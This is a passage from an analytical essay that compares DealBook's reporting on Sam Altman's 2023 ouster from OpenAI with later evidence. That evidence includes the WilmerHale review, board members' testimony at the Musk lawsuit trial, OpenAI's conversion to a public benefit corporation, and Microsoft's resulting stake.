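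"A bromance under pressure" followed on 18 October, just after The Times published a report on OpenAI and Microsoft based on conversations with 19 people. The Decoder's *Microsoft reconsidered OpenAI investment strategy after Altman's brief ouster* summarized the report. In the fall of 2023, Altman had asked Nadella for billions of dollars more, and Nadella had at first seemed willing. Altman's firing left Nadella "shocked and concerned", and he changed his mind. In June 2024, Microsoft let OpenAI sign a $10 billion computing deal with Oracle.

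This complicates the idea that Microsoft won the crisis. Microsoft had kept its partner, but it had also learned how suddenly it could lose one, and it became less willing to pay for everything. OpenAI now had a second supplier of computing power. The lack of one had left the directors vulnerable to pressure from Microsoft in November 2023, so a later board would have had somewhat more leverage.

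DealBook kept following the restructuring in 2025. The New York Times' *The Stakes for OpenAI's Plan B* seems to date from early May, since it also covers President Trump's idea of a tariff on foreign films. OpenAI announced that week that the nonprofit would keep control after all. "OpenAI's billions at stake" came out on 12 September, the morning after Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said that the nonprofit would also get a stake in the new company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) valued that stake at $100 billion or more. The nonprofit's 2% had been worth less than $2 billion at the price of the 2023 tender offer.

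### Altman at the summits of 2024 and 2026

Sorkin interviewed Altman at the summit on 4 December 2024, at Jazz at Lincoln Center in New York. He asked about reports that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was breaking down. "I don't think we're disentangling," Altman replied, according to Keegan's *Sam Altman denies OpenAI's Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches*. Altman added that he would not pretend there were "no misalignments or challenges".

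Much of the published coverage was about Musk, whom Trump had just put in charge of an effort to cut government spending. When Sorkin brought up a Wall Street Journal article on the subject, Altman said he believed "pretty strongly that Elon will do the right thing" (Fox Business, *OpenAI CEO 'not that worried' about Elon Musk's relationship with Trump*). Altman said his falling-out with Musk made him "tremendously sad", but he attributed Musk's lawsuit to business rivalry, saying "He's a competitor and we're doing well" (Fortune (2024)).

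AGI and its risks also came up. The summary of *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), The New York Times' podcast of the interview, mentions the prospects of AGI. Telecom Live, a trade site, reposted the introduction to an edited excerpt under the title *Sam Altman downplays the dangers of AI*. None of these accounts mentions a question about the firing or the board. Sorkin may well have asked one, since the accounts are short and each reporter picked out what was new that day, but if he did, the reporters evidently didn't consider Altman's answer news.

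By the summit of 18 November 2026, Anthropic was a day away from its expected stock market debut. Altman appeared with Brockman, and the interviewer asked him about Anthropic's safety practices. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he said (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He called "the race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing and said the moment required more caution. In its Charter, OpenAI had offered one way out of such a race by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It would have been worth asking Altman whether Anthropic could ever qualify, but the published accounts include no such question.

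Altman also talked about safety as a matter of human control. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) describes an interview with The Times on the same day, evidently this session, since the remarks on Nvidia match. Altman said that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed over the risks and the precautions. He said they discuss their differences and work toward a shared position. The EconoTimes article doesn't mention OpenAI's board, whose job in 2023 was to settle such matters if the executives got them wrong. Altman also said that OpenAI could succeed without either of them, which is nearly the opposite of what its employees had told the board three years earlier.

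The closest the interviewer came to asking about November 2023 was a question about another company. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November. Nearly 200,000 people had signed a petition for his return, and Nvidia's board had ruled it out the day before the session. When the interviewer asked whether Huang could come back, Altman declined to give a view. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen'*, Altman "did not appreciate" having "everybody on Earth speculating with some random theory".

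He was answering a question about Huang, and Constantin reports nothing that ties the remark to OpenAI. It could still be heard as a reference to his own firing, especially because he used the past tense, and he may have meant it that way. The parallel gave the interviewer an opening to ask when a board should hold out against a popular chief executive's supporters. Few people had more experience to draw on for an answer than Altman and Brockman, but neither Constantin nor Katz reports such a question.

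### The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, accusing them of infringing its copyright by using its articles to build AI systems. Both companies deny the claims. From then on, DealBook was covering a company that its owner was suing. The November issues and the Musk interview came before the suit, but the dispute had already begun, as The Times had approached both companies about its articles in April 2023.

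DealBook was inconsistent in disclosing The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 29 February 2024, it mentioned The Times in a parenthesis about media companies suing OpenAI, and the next day it stated that The Times had sued both companies. "Musk v. Altman", on 2 March, had no disclosure, though it needed one most because it assessed another plaintiff's case against OpenAI. On 15 May, the suit appeared only in an item about publishers and AI search, well below the item on Sutskever. The edited excerpt from the 2024 summit has the fullest disclosure, including the companies' denial. Altman also addressed the suit in that interview.

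He has also used it against Times journalists. At a live show with Newton and the Times columnist Kevin Roose, he asked within minutes whether they were going to discuss "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". Whatever its merits, the question was a good way to put his interviewers on the defensive. Picciano reproduces an account of the evening in *OpenAI's Sam Altman versus The New York Times*.

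The Times's suit against OpenAI gives the newspaper a financial reason to want OpenAI to lose in court. That doesn't show that anyone at DealBook wrote with this in mind, and there is little sign of it in the 2024 issues. DealBook explained Musk's self-interest, quoted mostly skeptical lawyers on his case, and in May was too generous to Altman. Its harshest wording, that the SEC was asking whether *Altman* misled investors, could be the result of ordinary shortening. Bias in what DealBook chose to cover would be harder to detect, and the November issues are a poor baseline because only summaries of them are available. Sorkin also has the opposite incentive, to go easy on chief executives, because his summit depends on them agreeing to appear, and DealBook's disclosures about the lawsuit don't cover that.

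## What later came out, and how DealBook's account compares

When DealBook covered the crisis in November 2023, the directors had told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. By May 2026, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who voted to remove him, had explained their votes under oath.

### Why the board acted

WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024. Its lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, they found that the directors fired Altman because of a loss of trust between him and them, and that the directors' public statement had accurately given their reasons. They also found that the decision had not been driven by concerns about product safety or security, OpenAI's finances, the speed of its work,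 or what it had told investors, customers and partners. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale concluded that the directors were sincere, but the summary leaves open whether Altman had in fact misled them. The review's independence was also limited. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, made up the committee that chose the law firm and oversaw its work, according to an update in the messages from Altman and Taylor. OpenAI released a few paragraphs of conclusions without the evidence, and the new board, not WilmerHale, declared "full confidence" in Altman.

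Toner had begun to give her side earlier. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner denied the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work and complained that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. She went much further in May 2024, saying in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright.

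For example, she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter, as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) reported. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. According to PYMNTS, she said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

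The ChatGPT example is the best known and probably the weakest. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes a remark by Andrew Mayne that the underlying model had been public since March 2022, and adds that nobody expected the chatbot to become so popular. On that view, Altman's silence was misconduct only if the board had told him to report such launches, and there is no public evidence that it had. The charge about safety processes is more serious, because overseeing safety was central to the board's job. Taylor replied for OpenAI by pointing to the WilmerHale review, but that review had found a loss of trust, which is what Toner was describing.

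In 2025 Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, made the safety charge more specific in a book about Altman and OpenAI based on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. If Hagey's sources are right, the paperwork contradicted Altman, which is better evidence than a director's general impression of him.

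Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also drew on documents in a 16,000-word New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, which covered much more than the firing. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". "Alleged" is an important qualifier because a memo proves only what its author believed at the time, and Sutskever and Amodei both went on to run competitors of OpenAI. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) also discusses how Altman promotes OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders.

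Musk's suit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland in late April 2026, and much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. She described a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", and said the process began when Sutskever confided his worries to her. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about the problem for about a year.

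McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, as Piedmont Exedra reported. She said they were also hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

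The testimony of Murati and Sutskever carries particular weight because both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which makes their complaints hard to dismiss as those of the losing side. But the witnesses were not fully independent of one another. Sutskever had written his memo for the other directors, so Toner and McCauley were partly relying on him. By 2026, he and Murati also each had their own AI company.

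Altman rejected the charge, testifying that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Quartz (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he was *completely* trustworthy, Altman first answered "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes. Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming.

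DealBook's Monday issue, going by its summary, gave a lack of candor as the reason for the firing. Later evidence supports that explanation well, but not the one DealBook gave on Tuesday, the speed of commercialization. Toner denied that reason within weeks, and WilmerHale later specifically ruled out the pace of development. DealBook could not have known about Sutskever's memo or the missing safety approvals, but it could have given more weight to the directors' statement and Shear's denial, which were already public.

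Tuesday's explanation was still partly right. The Times reconstruction that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried in December 2023 described directors "united by a concern" that AI could become more intelligent than humans, and a board that grew "jumpier" after ChatGPT came out. Directors with that worry would take a false report about a safety review much more seriously than most boards would. That fear probably helps explain why Altman's alleged dishonesty mattered so much to them, even if they did not object to any particular product.

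DealBook's issue of 29 February 2024 treated the accusation about candor as a natural matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission, but WilmerHale found that OpenAI's statements to investors had played no part in the board's decision. DealBook also wrote that secrecy around Altman's chip project was one reason for the firing. That may be true, but the project does not appear in the WilmerHale summary or among Toner's examples.

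### Whether the structure was at fault

Mathews argued on the Monday of the crisis that no board could have taken billions from Microsoft and stayed free of its control. Sutskever's change of mind is good evidence for this view. He had documented the case against Altman, and if he couldn't hold out for more than three days, it's hard to see which director could have. He testified that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, so he reversed himself without having decided that his complaints were wrong. He also had money at stake. *Highlights musk v altman openai* reports that evidence unsealed before the trial put his vested shares at $4 billion at the time of the firing.

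Others blamed the directors. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, was already drawing lessons for other boards that Monday. WilmerHale later found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they expected the firing to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Their failure to foresee this is the most damaging finding against them, because Altman's popularity with the staff and Microsoft's importance to OpenAI were well known.

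Toner defended the secrecy on The TED AI Show, saying the directors were sure Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans. McCauley's testimony partly supports this, since she said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees after the firing and calling it an "evil coup". But the fear of being undermined justifies secrecy only before the decision. Even after Altman knew, the directors gave no examples to the staff or to Microsoft. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor, and he called the firing "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

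Explaining the decision might have won over some executives, particularly as Murati shared several of the directors' complaints, but it would not have removed the pressure from Microsoft or from employees with shares to sell. The directors prepared badly, even though the structure left them so exposed that they needed to prepare unusually well.

McCauley pointed to another weakness, one that would have existed even if OpenAI had remained a pure charity without Microsoft's money. She had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but the structure worked only if the organization's leaders kept the board informed.

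DealBook's Tuesday issue identified the tension between OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, and later evidence supports that account. DealBook could not have known how little the directors had investigated. Judging by the summaries, it underplayed how much the board relied on Altman for information. That reliance connects the board's complaint about his candor to the question of OpenAI's structure.

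### What replaced the structure

OpenAI at first kept the nonprofit in charge but changed who sat on its board. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors were added: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a board committee on mission and strategy.

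The new directors had far more experience running large organizations than the old ones. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI, in late 2024. A hotline might have brought complaints like Murati's to the directors sooner, but they would still need to know what to ask about a safety test.

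The larger change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation and dropped the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the conversion proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit could still formally do what it did in 2023, but nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards at the time of the conversion, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overseeing themselves.

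At the trial, a lawyer for Microsoft put the nonprofit's stake at $200 billion, a little under a quarter of the $852 billion valuation that Ortutay and O'Brien give for OpenAI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 and the 2025 conversion, without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more with a more careful board.

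Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he had to assume that the facts they gave him were true. His objection is still reasonable. The nonprofit could hold a $200 billion stake and still have received less than a fair price for its old right to everything above the investors' caps. Whether the price was fair depends on how likely OpenAI was ever to exceed the caps, which nobody can calculate with much confidence.

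On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, which left the matter unsettled. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the verdict as "essentially on a technicality". Musk had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and no ruling from that court had appeared by early December 2026.

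DealBook's legal coverage had prepared readers for Musk to lose, though he lost because he filed too late, not because of the problems with standing and contract that Livni and Hirsch had explained in March 2024. OpenAI's conversion also makes DealBook's reading of Altman's return as a decisive victory for commercialization look more accurate than it did at the time. Two years after his return, the profit caps were gone, several of the main safety staff had left, and Altman was back on the board. DealBook could not have foreseen that the nonprofit would keep legal control and end up with so large a stake.

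### Whether Microsoft gained control

Microsoft never got a vote on OpenAI's board. A week after Altman's return, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft settled for an observer who could attend meetings and see confidential information. It gave up the observer seat in July 2024, while competition regulators in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership. By then, Nadella's doubts about investing more had helped push OpenAI toward other suppliers of computing power, including Oracle.

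GeekWire reports that the partnership eventually brought Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI and a commitment from OpenAI to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft invested roughly $13 billion, and at the $852 billion valuation its stake would be worth about $230 billion, less any dilution from later share sales. In 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company, but the caps then in place limited what it could earn from that holding.

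The conversion also meant that the nonprofit board could no longer decide alone whether OpenAI had built AGI. The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and Schizer testified that Microsoft's claim on revenue after AGI had grown. That weakened one of the few powers the directors could have used against their largest investor without firing anyone. Musk had also accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust, but the jurors never reached that claim, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains.

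Microsoft may never have wanted to run OpenAI. In December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella noticed that Amazon's cloud business was among the donors. "AWS seems to have sneaked in there," he wrote in an internal message that GeekWire found. Within months Microsoft was courting OpenAI too. Nadella did not need a board seat to get the $250 billion commitment, which gave him the cloud customer he had missed in 2015.

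On the Wednesday of the crisis, DealBook rightly left open whether Microsoft would gain influence. Its writers could not have known that the episode would make Nadella warier of OpenAI. They seem to have underplayed how much Microsoft could gain through contracts while OpenAI's board remained formally independent of it.
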